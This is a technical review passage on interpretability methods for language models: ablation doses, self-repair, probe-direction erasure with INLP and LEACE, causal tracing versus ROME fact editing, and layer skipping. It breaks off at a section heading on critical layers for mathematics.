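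As the residual stream grows, features from earlier layers have less influence because each layer normalizes the stream before using it. A feature that makes up 10% of the stream's length at layer 5 and keeps the same absolute size makes up only about 2% at layer 41, so deleting it at layer 41 removes a smaller share of the next layer's input. The effect of the deletion would shrink with depth even if every layer gave the feature equal weight.

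Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that growth of the residual stream lets a model discard old information. To cancel a feature exactly, a layer would have to write its opposite at the right size, but normalization removes the stream's actual size from the layer's input. It is easier to write new features slightly larger than old ones, which makes the old ones relatively smaller. They present this as a guess, and they did not fully work out how the weights produce the growth.

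The growth of the residual stream across layers also affects whether later layers can restore a deleted feature. Suppose a feature always makes up 10% of the stream's length and each layer can write at most 5 units of it. Two layers can restore the feature when the stream is 100 units long, but it takes ten layers when the stream is 500 units long.

This example assumes that layers do not write more as the stream grows, but models differ in this. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that attention and MLP outputs grew more slowly than the stream, especially the attention outputs. It notes that training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but that most training includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) also attributes the weak influence of deep layers to norm growth.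 In GPT2-XL, however, both kinds of output grew about as fast as the stream, although the attention outputs fell behind after roughly layer 30. To estimate how much a model's later layers can repair, a researcher therefore has to measure how much those layers write as well as how much the stream's norm grows.

Normalization also makes the remaining components larger when one is deleted. For example, a stream of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. If a researcher deletes the first number, the stream is (0, 4), which scales to (0, 1). The second number's scaled value rises by 25%, from 0.8 to 1, although the researcher didn't change that number.

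A single direction in a large model usually accounts for only a small part of the residual stream. After a direction is deleted, normalization scales up the rest of the stream. The increase is only 0.5% if the deleted component had 10% of the stream's length, but about 15% if it had half. The same direction can have a small share at one layer and a large share at another, so this rescaling may explain part of the difference between two layers in a sweep.

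### Edits close to the output

A component's direct effect on a token's logit is what its own output adds to that logit, with all later components held at their original values. Its total effect also includes every change it causes in later layers. After the last layer, no layers remain, so the two effects are equal apart from the final normalization.

A deletion at this point has an effect that follows from simple arithmetic. With $h$ for the final normalized vector, $u$ for the deleted unit direction and $w_t$ for the vector that converts $h$ into the logit of token $t$, the change is approximately

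$$\Delta \text{logit}_t \approx -(h \cdot u)(w_t \cdot u).$$

Suppose the French word "chat" has a logit of 12 and the English word "cat" has a logit of 10. After the last layer, $h$ has a value of 2 along a language direction, and the word vectors have values of 1.5 for "chat" and −0.5 for "cat" along it. Deleting the direction at this point lowers the logit of "chat" by 3 and raises that of "cat" by 1, so the model writes "cat" instead of "chat". This shows that the direction helps distinguish French from English words in the output, but not that any layer used the language of the question to work out the answer, since all the layers had already run.

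Removing a direction only after the last layer can also understate its importance. If the direction adds the same amount to every candidate word's score, removing it there has no effect on the choice between words, even if the middle layers depend on it heavily.

In a 32-layer model, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while ablating very late layers had an almost entirely direct effect. So if an ablation at layer 3 and another at layer 30 each lowered accuracy by 20 points, the first would probably do so by disturbing computations in later layers, and the second by changing the scores of particular words.

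### Self-repair

Early ablation studies generally assumed that deleting a component would cost at least its direct effect, and more if other components depended on it. McGrath and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in 2023 with Chinchilla 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they

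1. ran the model and recorded how much each attention and MLP part directly added to the logit of the model's top token;
2. replaced the output of one part with its output on a different prompt, a method known as resample ablation, and repeated this with 15 prompts;
3. measured the top token's logit again, along with the direct effects of all later parts.

For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the top token's logit by less than the ablated part had contributed, because later layers compensated for some of the loss. In one example, ablating attention at layer 18 made attention at layer 20 contribute more. This compensation is called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less after an ablation.

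At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing an attention part that had contributed 2 units would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.6. The direct effect of the ablated attention part predicted the compensation best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from the MLP parts, whereas attention contributed more after ablations at earlier layers.

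A layer sweep can understate how much an attention component in the middle of the model normally contributes, because later layers compensate for its loss. Removing an equally large contribution near the end would have a larger effect, because few layers remain to compensate. Researchers had previously suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. But Chinchilla 7B also compensates and was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for the effect.

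McGrath and colleagues describe two simple mechanisms that can make an ablation appear harmless. In erasure, a later component always subtracts what an earlier one wrote, so the output is the same whether the earlier component writes anything. In self-repair, the later component is inactive until the earlier one's output is removed, then supplies that output itself. Both produce a total effect of zero, so the ablation result alone cannot distinguish them.

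In 2024, Rushing and Nanda extended this research from whole attention layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to general text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mainly for heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. When the same head was ablated, later components might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another.

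Some of the repair involved no other head or MLP part at all. It came from LayerNorm, a common form of normalization, which divides the final stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. If an ablation shortens the stream and the factor falls to $S'$, the correct token's logit changes by

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE},$$

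where $\Delta \mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the correct token has a logit of 15, that the head contributed 0.5 of it, and that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has made up for more than half of the loss, because it applies to the whole logit and not just to the head's small share.

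The replacement value affects how often ablation shortens the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The stream became shorter on 91% of these tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean replacement and all of them after zero replacement. Across models, LayerNorm compensated for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They consider this figure rough because they had to cap extreme values between 0 and 100% to calculate it.

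Another mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds 2 units to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.4, for a net contribution of 0.6. Ablating the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2. The apparent repair is 1.4 units, although no other component has taken over its function.

A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. However, the neurons that compensated most varied between texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but these changes largely cancelled out.

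Both studies replaced the output of individual components, whereas many language studies delete a direction from the whole stream. The 70% figure does not apply to those deletions, because they also remove everything that other earlier components wrote along the direction. To see how the removal layer matters in this case, suppose that in the anti-erasure example a component at layer 10 writes the 2 units into the stream, a neuron at layer 20 subtracts 1.4, and the output depends on what remains. Deleting the direction after layer 15 removes 2 units and reduces the output by 0.6, while deleting it after layer 25 removes 0.6 units and also reduces the output by 0.6. Apparent repair falls from 70% to zero between the two layers, even though the output loses the same amount.

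### The dose of an ablation

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a single mechanism resembling erasure explains it. In their account, the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated component in the unmodified model. The ablation weakens the signal they oppose, so their opposition weakens too.

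To test this, they needed to vary the strength of an intervention gradually, since a single deletion cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion. They used pairs of statements that differ in one detail, such that one is true and the other false, and asked models to judge each statement. A neuron that helps with the judgement has a different activation on each statement in a pair. With $m$ for the midpoint between the two activations and $\Delta$ for the partner's activation minus the neuron's own, the dose of setting the neuron to a value $v$ is

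$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement, 1 on its false partner, and 3.4 on average over the whole dataset. On the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the activation at 5. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, 3, which favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 sets it to 1, the value from the false statement.

| Value given to the neuron | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
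|---|---|---|
| 5 (value on the true statement) | +1 | −1 |
| 1 (value on the false statement) | −1 | +1 |
| 3 (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (zero replacement) | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 3.4 (dataset mean) | +0.2 | −0.2 |

In this example, zero replacement gives both statements a stronger "false" signal than the false statement normally has. Mean replacement is close to neutral here, but not for every pair. If the activations were 3.2 and 2.8, the same mean of 3.4 would give the true statement a dose of +2, because the formula divides by the small difference between the two activations. With resample ablation, the dose depends on the other prompt. If that prompt comes from a balanced set of true and false statements, the dose is usually near +1 or −1.

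Ahmad and colleagues ran the experiment on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using between 478 and 598 pairs that each model judged correctly. They measured the verdict margin, the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong answer. In every model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on this margin. The researchers then looked for later neurons and directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", and measured them in two steps:

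1. Set the core neurons to a chosen dose.
2. In the altered model, replace the later component's activation with its activation on the partner statement. The resulting fall in the margin is the component's contribution at that dose.

The contribution was close to a straight line in the dose,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the coupling to it. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal, and one with a positive $\gamma_r$ is a relay, which passes it on. Of 81 later components, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays.

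One counterweight is a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral 7B, for which both $\text{own}_r$ and $\gamma_r$ are about −0.4. The line gives a contribution of −0.8 in the unmodified model, −0.4 at the neutral dose of 0, and zero at a dose of −1. The neuron follows the same line whatever the dose, so an ablation that delivers a dose of 0 would show 0.4 units of repair, and one that delivers −1 would show 0.8.

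The researchers also tested the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small, for which earlier work had identified the relevant heads. They varied the dose on two name movers in layer 9 and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten, including five of the backup name movers, followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. So these backups were already counteracting the name movers before any ablation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they act only once the name movers are removed. Mean replacement delivered an average dose near zero in this task, but for one of the two name movers, the dose was above +1 or below −1 in 40% of the pairs.

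Within these experiments, the evidence that the opposition exists before the ablation is strong, but the exact form of the rule is less certain. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range, but a curve through the same points predicted them better, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere, because the main task required only a one-word verdict and the researchers selected the later components for their connection to truth-related words. They also say they cannot rule out that, in other settings, some components have no coupling in the unmodified model and become active only after an ablation.

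The main finding of the earlier studies still holds. Ablating a component often does less harm than its direct effect would predict, and later components account for part of the difference. The claim that the model responds to damage by activating backup components is now much weaker, at least for the components that Ahmad and colleagues tested. They did not test Chinchilla 7B, so whether a counterweight explains the increased contribution of its attention at layer 20 is still unknown. The 70% figure also depends on the doses that resample ablation happened to produce, and other replacement values might have given a different one.

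The LayerNorm result is also consistent with Ahmad and colleagues' finding that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. They swapped activations instead of removing them, and a swap need not reduce the norm of the residual stream. They note that their figure does not apply to ordinary deletions, which do tend to reduce the norm.

The dose also matters when comparing layers. The formula from Ahmad and colleagues applies to the earlier sweep example, although they did not study language directions. In that example, a typical French question and its English counterpart have values of 3 and 1 at layer 5, and of 21 and 19 at layer 25. For the French question, zero replacement gives a dose of −2 at layer 5 and −20 at layer 25. A counterweight would respond much more strongly at layer 25, at least until its response levelled off, so the sweep would appear to show more self-repair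 there. Setting the value to the midpoint of each pair avoids this problem because the dose is then 0 at both layers.

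## Is a feature most needed at the layer where it is easiest to read?

Researchers often choose the layer for an ablation by training a probe at every layer and picking the one where the probe is most accurate. This assumes that a model depends on a feature most where the feature is easiest to read. The assumption fails in the copying network above, where a probe can read $a$ perfectly after layer 2 even though nothing later uses it. In trained models, the layer where a feature is easiest to read can also differ from the layer where it is most needed, but how much they differ depends on how researchers define and measure "needed".

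| Property of a layer | What it means | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | A linear classifier can predict the feature from this layer | Probe accuracy |
| Fragility | The model does worse when one direction at this layer is missing | Loss of task accuracy after deleting the probe's direction |
| Necessity | The model cannot do the task when this layer no longer contains the feature | Loss of task accuracy after a deletion that leaves nothing for a new probe to find |

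### Tasks with a known internal variable

Nobody knows exactly which variable a model should compute for a feature such as "French", so when deleting the feature does no harm, there are many possible explanations. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang avoids this problem by training models on formal tasks, where the input determines the correct value at every position.

- **Parity.** The model reads ones and zeros and reports after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For 1, 0, 1, 1, the answers are odd, odd, even, odd.
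- **S3 composition.** Each token either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the model reports which of the six possible orders results. Unlike in parity, the order of the tokens matters.
- **Bracket depth.** The model reads two kinds of brackets and reports how many are currently open, up to ten. For "([])", the answers are 1, 2, 1, 0.

The main experiments use networks with four layers and 128 numbers per vector, including a transformer, two versions of Mamba and two older recurrent designs. Jiang also fine-tuned three pretrained language models on these tasks: Mamba-130M (24 layers), Pythia-160M (12 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers, brackets only). Each model had four training runs with different random seeds. The largest has 410 million parameters, far fewer than the models in most studies of language features.

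The layer where a feature becomes readable depends on the task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes for parity scored 0.11, 0.39, 0.66 and 1.00 after the four layers of the small transformer. Probes for bracket depth scored 0.99 after the first layer, probably because depth is just the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones.

The training target also affects how easily a feature can be read. Jiang trained four-layer transformers on the same sequences, some to predict bracket depth and others to predict the type of the innermost open bracket. After the third layer, a probe for bracket type scored 0.96 in the models trained on type and 0.54, close to chance, in those trained on depth. This difference did not appear in models with 1.4 billion parameters.

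### Deleting a probe's direction

The basic experiment has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the residual stream after one layer.
2. Delete the probe's direction there while the model runs, and record the loss of task accuracy.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations.

New probes recovered the original accuracy, whereas they would have performed at chance if the deletion had removed the feature. For bracket depth after the transformer's first layer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. For parity after Mamba's last layer, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Across all the small networks and tasks, accuracy ended within 0.02 of its original value in 58 of 60 runs. Accuracy also recovered after Jiang deleted every direction that the first probe used, such as all ten that distinguish the eleven possible depths.

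A vector with two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature $y$ is either 0 or 1 and the model writes it twice, so that $h = (y, y)$. If the probe uses only the first number, deleting its direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second number. The model fails if later layers use the first number, even though the vector still contains $y$, but its output stays the same if they use the second, even though it may need $y$ for every answer. So neither a large drop in performance nor the absence of one shows whether the model needs the feature.

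Deleting one direction would be enough in this example, but the researcher deletes the wrong one. By the theorem in *LEACE*, no linear classifier can predict the class after a deletion if and only if the deletion makes the class averages equal. Here the averages are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so deleting the direction along (1, 1) turns both into (0, 0) and erases $y$ completely. Jiang's experiments test directions taken from probe weights, so the paper's subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", is too broad.

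Probe directions can also fail because of how their weights are scaled. Jiang trains each probe on standardized activations, in which every coordinate has the same variance, and then converts its weights back to the original scale, which gives more weight to coordinates that barely vary. In Mamba-130M on parity, the activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one, so the loss of 0.02% after deleting it doesn't show whether the model uses parity.

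The same criticism applies to safety probes. A forum post, *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, objects that researchers often extract a direction and show that adding it changes behaviour, but don't test whether the model needs it. Adding the direction only tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour.

### Deleting everything a linear probe can find

For a better test of necessity, Jiang used INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its directions, and compared the result with deleting equally many random directions. The paper reports the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance:

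$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}.$$

On parity, where chance is 50%, a fall from 100% to 75% is a relative drop of 0.5. The table gives averages and standard deviations over four seeds.

| Model and task | Directions deleted | Relative drop with INLP | Relative drop with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer transformer, parity | 96 of 128 | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.001 |
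| Four-layer Mamba, parity | 72 of 128 | 0.46 ± 0.40 | 0.000 |
| Four-layer transformer, bracket depth | 32 of 128 | 0.83 ± 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 140 of 768 | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 255 of 768 | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, bracket depth | 256 of 768 | 0.92 ± 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, bracket depth | 256 of 768 | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 0.10 |

These results reverse what the single-direction deletions suggested. On parity and S3 composition, deleting one direction in the small networks reduced performance by at most 4.9%. INLP reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while deleting random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The paper is not fully consistent, since an appendix gives single-direction losses on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, but even these are well below the losses with INLP.

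Jiang concludes that the models depend on the representations that probes can read. The parity and S3 composition results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because Jiang erased each feature at the first layer where it was readable, which was nearly always the last layer of the small networks. Only normalization and the output step remain after that layer. If the output step is linear, as it usually is, it can hardly use a feature that no linear probe can find, so a large loss is almost guaranteed. In the pretrained models, at most two layers remained after the deletions on parity. The bracket depth result in the small transformer is more informative, because Jiang deleted the directions after the first layer and the next three layers still failed to make up for the loss.

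In one of the four Mamba runs on parity, removing only 23 directions with INLP lowered a new probe's accuracy to 0.514, but the model's accuracy did not fall. Parity may have survived in a nonlinear form that the final normalization made usable again.

Most of the erasures in the pretrained models were incomplete, with only 4 of 16 runs reaching chance before the limit of 256 directions. On parity, new probes still scored 0.54 in Pythia-160M and 0.64 in Mamba-130M after the deletions, where chance is 0.5. Jiang therefore treats the losses as a lower bound on the losses complete erasure would cause.

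But the losses may also overstate how much the model needs the feature, because INLP can delete other information along with it. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues checked for this in BERT by supplying the true labels after the deletion. Jiang did not run that test, and deleting random directions is not a full substitute. Deleting 96 random directions out of 128 barely hurt the small transformer's performance on parity, presumably because parity was still readable from the other 32 dimensions. Other information that the model needs could likewise survive a random deletion but be lost with INLP.

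INLP may also leave nonlinear traces of the feature. On unaltered activations at the main layers, a small nonlinear network read the features at most 0.75 percentage points better than a linear probe. This suggests the features are mostly linear there, but it doesn't show what remains after a deletion.

### Fragility from layer to layer

To compare layers, Jiang went back to deleting a single probe direction, because INLP often could not finish even at one layer of the pretrained models. The sweep therefore measures how fragile each layer is, not whether the model needs the feature there. The table shows the results for bracket depth. Layers are numbered from zero, so L11 is the last layer of Pythia-160M and L23 is the last layer of the other two models.

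| Model | Layer with the best probe | Relative drop there | Most fragile layer | Relative drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L11 (98.8% accurate) | 18.6% ± 3.9 | L7 | 30.2% ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | L22 (98.8%) | 3.8% ± 4.5 | L9 | 21.2% ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | L23 (99.0%) | 0.7% ± 0.6 | L19 | 46.3% ± 19.9 |

In all three models, the most fragile layer came before the layer with the best probe. At the most fragile layers, ablating the probe's direction did at least 41 times as much damage as ablating random directions.

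The gap is clearest in Mamba-130M. Between L19 and L23, the loss fell from 46.3% to less than 1% while probe accuracy kept rising. The last layers may write depth along more directions, so that each one matters less, but Jiang does not establish the cause. The late layers still carry the answer. When Jiang copied the whole vector after L22 at one position from a run on one input into a run on another, the first input's answer regained 98.4% of its logit advantage.

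The evidence from the Pythia models is weaker. In Pythia-410M, the standard deviation at L9 is larger than the average loss. In Pythia-160M, the loss at L7 is about 12 percentage points higher than at L11, but the standard error of that difference is roughly 10 points if the two measurements are independent. The paper also describes the loss at L11 as near zero in one place and gives it as 18.6% in another. The values for L7 and L9 are probably somewhat too high because they are the largest of many noisy averages.

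The best layer for reading is also poorly defined in Pythia-160M, where probes are close to their maximum from L6 onwards. Jiang usually takes the earliest layer within half a point of the maximum. By that rule, the readable layer is between L6 and L10, depending on the seed, and this range includes the most fragile layer. In Mamba-130M, the same rule gives L20 to L23, which is still later than L19.

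Parity and S3 composition give no useful comparison between layers. The largest loss for Pythia-160M on parity was 3.6% ± 6.4, and at no layer of Mamba-130M was the loss three times as large as with random directions. Jiang also deleted all of a probe's directions at each layer and compared this with deleting equally many random ones. On parity, the random deletion did at least as much damage at 22 of Mamba-130M's 24 layers. Without that comparison, a small loss at an early layer might have looked like evidence that the model uses parity there.

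A sweep of this kind also deletes a different direction at each layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* tracked 17 concepts in 29 models and divided each model's layers into stretches around the peaks in separation between a concept's classes. A concept's direction at the start of its main stretch had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285 with its direction at the end. Repeated estimates at the same layer had a similarity of about 0.97, so noise does not explain the change.

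The study also tested whether the layer just after a stretch is a better place to take a direction than the peak inside it. The later layer beat the peak in 69% of cases, but it beat other layers at a similar depth in only 53%, which is no better than chance. Its advantage came only from being later in the model. These comparisons measured how well classes separated in the activations, not the model's behaviour.

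To compare how much a feature is needed at different layers, researchers would have to erase it completely at each layer in turn, which Jiang did not attempt. LEACE might make this feasible, since it needs to remove at most ten directions to erase the differences between eleven depths. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer, to remove syntactic features from models trained on translation and semantic parsing. New probes for the removed features then scored at most 9.7%, while performance on word-for-word translation fell only slightly. Applying LEACE to one layer at a time could show which layer matters, which scrubbing every layer does not.

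### Ties and mismatched vectors

The layer with the highest probe accuracy can change for reasons unrelated to how the model works. On bracket depth, every small network had two to four consecutive layers with a probe accuracy of exactly 1.000, so small differences between runs determined which layer was selected. For the four-layer Mamba, two seeds selected L2 and the other two L3. Deleting the probe's direction reduced performance by 12% to 14% at L2 and had no effect at L3. Averaging these results would suggest that the seeds had produced very different models, although the difference came from the choice of layer.

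Jiang's rule of taking the earliest layer close to the maximum prevents this. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) proposes another rule, selecting the layer where the average probe score for inputs with the concept rises most steeply. The residual stream can carry a concept forward for many layers after the model has formed it, so high accuracy at a layer isn't enough to show that the concept formed there. The steepest rise may be a better guide to where the model builds the concept, but the model may use it at a different layer.

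Probing one vector and editing another can also change the result, a risk described earlier for Mamba. In Pythia, the last entry in the software's list of layer activations is the stream after the final normalization, while an edit to the last layer acts on the stream before it. A first analysis with mismatched vectors suggested that Mamba-130M had no fragile layer. When Jiang probed and edited the same vector, Mamba-130M had the largest loss of the three models.

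A layer where probes are accurate can be a poor place to change behaviour. *Stories in Space* (2026) chose layer 9 for steering because probes for all its topics were close to their best there. Adding the probe's direction at that layer alone did not change the model's behaviour. The altered signal was visible at first but disappeared within a few layers. Adding the direction over a range of layers made the effect last to the output.

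### Earlier evidence from BERT and from images

Before Jiang's study, Elazar and colleagues tested six grammatical and semantic properties in BERT. They found no correlation between how accurately a probe read a property from the final layer and how much word prediction suffered when they removed that property with INLP. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but phrase boundaries are a clear case. Probes detected the start and end of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction, from 94.0% to 94.2% and 94.3% respectively.

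They also removed properties from one of BERT's 12 layers at a time and subtracted the damage done by removing random directions. When the word to be predicted was hidden, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. When the word was visible, probes could read its part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but the damage from removing it peaked at layer 11, at 41 percentage points.

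Part of this difference may come from how easily later layers can restore the information. With the word visible, probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy after a removal in the first seven layers, perhaps because those layers could recompute the part of speech from the word. With the word hidden, removal at layer 2 left later probes at 33% to 42% accuracy, close to the 32% from always guessing the most common class. Removing a feature from an early layer can therefore cause a lasting loss, even if a probe reads the feature poorly at that layer.

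The exact layers are less certain because they depend on INLP. In the *LEACE* experiments described earlier, a more precise removal method shifted the peak for part of speech in BERT to a later layer. The random controls for the final layer also did not replicate well. In the original study, accuracy was 12% after the removal of fine part-of-speech labels and 56% after a matched random deletion. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment, random deletion did more damage than the targeted removal. Their version of INLP deleted 765 of BERT's 768 dimensions, compared with 585 in the original.

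Readability and effects on behaviour can also differ between positions in the same layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions affected the answer, although probes could read the count only weakly there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately at those positions, but changing the activations there had no effect. By then, attention had apparently moved the count to a separate summary position that the model uses for its answer, much as in the copying network.

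### Where a fact is found and where an edit works

A similar gap appears in research on changing the facts that a model states. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared two measurements in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and six billion parameters. The first was causal tracing, which looks for the layers that carry a fact:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In their example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
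2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which lowers the probability to 0.001.
3. Copy the saved MLP outputs from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run, and measure how much of the probability returns.

The second measurement was how well an edit works at a given layer. The experiment tested ROME on 652 facts at nine layers. ROME changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best at layers with strong tracing results. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero.

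The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. These figures may somewhat understate the usefulness of tracing, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation was therefore between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. Success varied more with other editing methods and goals, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Locating facts by setting activations to zero, a form of ablation, led to the same conclusion.

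Tracing helped most in a task that Hase and colleagues designed to resemble it, where the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject. Even there, it explained only about 3% more of the variation. They conclude that tracing shows where activations carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can override it. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Their tests used short English prompts and no model larger than GPT-J.

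Later papers mostly support this result. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that found the same weak relationship in more models, and it uses gradients instead to choose which layers to edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) shows that the layer found by tracing can depend on how the prompt is worded. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, tracing pointed to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on which of three prompts was used. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common such shifts are.

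*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a partial exception in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in hidden tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing results and editing success rose and fell together across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working well at layers where the tracing results had weakened. The LLaDA result compares overall trends across layers, while Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether tracing an individual fact predicts how well an edit of that fact will work, so even this result does not directly contradict theirs.

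## What removing whole layers shows about language and reasoning

A researcher can remove an entire layer, rather than a single feature, and see which tasks the model does worse on. If a model without layer 23 still writes fluent English but makes arithmetic mistakes, language and mathematics seem to depend on different layers. This method needs no probe or labelled examples, so the researcher doesn't have to find the right direction to remove, but it removes everything the layer does at once.

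### Ways to disable a layer

In layer skipping, a layer's input becomes its output unchanged, so $h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1}$. Setting all the attention and MLP weights to zero has the same effect, because the layer then adds nothing to the residual stream. Layer swapping keeps every layer but runs two neighbours in the opposite order, for example 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. A weight lesion damages a layer without removing it, for example by adding random noise to its weights, so the researcher can vary the amount of damage.

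Skipping layer 15 removes everything that layer would have written to the residual stream, not only information about language, but leaves what layers 1 to 14 wrote. If layer 5 writes a "French" feature, the feature is still there after the skip, whereas deleting the French direction after layer 15 would remove it. A model could therefore depend on a feature throughout and still work without any single later layer.

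Skipping a layer also has no matched random control, since there is no random layer of the same size to remove. Researchers instead compare the effects of skipping different layers, or of skipping the same layer on different tasks. Part of the damage may come from a mismatch between the remaining layers. If layer 15 is skipped, for example, layer 16 receives the output of layer 14, although it was trained on the output of layer 15.

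### Robust middle layers and the four-stage account

Early results suggested that most layers were dispensable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial when layers were deleted one at a time. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

In 2024, Lad and colleagues skipped each layer and swapped each adjacent pair in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Without retraining, the altered models typically retained 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. The main exception was the first layer, where skipping or swapping was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though not in GPT-2. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than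 skipping one, which suggests that the order of neighbouring layers matters less there than their presence.

From this pattern and several other measurements, they proposed that models process text in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization (first layers) | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Skipping is catastrophic, and attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
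| Feature engineering (up to about the middle) | Builds features such as the meaning of a word in its context | Probes for word meaning improve, while the next token is still uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling (from about the middle) | Turns these features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and are densest at a depth of about 0.85 |
| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Removes features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens take over |

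Removing layers shows that a model is sensitive to losing layers at either end and robust to losing those in the middle, but the evidence for four stages comes mostly from probes, attention patterns and neuron counts. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

We can also infer little about reasoning from this account. Predicting most tokens in ordinary text takes no multi-step reasoning, so a model could lose that ability and still predict nearly all of them. The study's benchmarks show a similar trend, but they only test whether a model can give a plausible continuation, answer an easy science question or predict the last word of a passage.

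### Critical layers for mathematics

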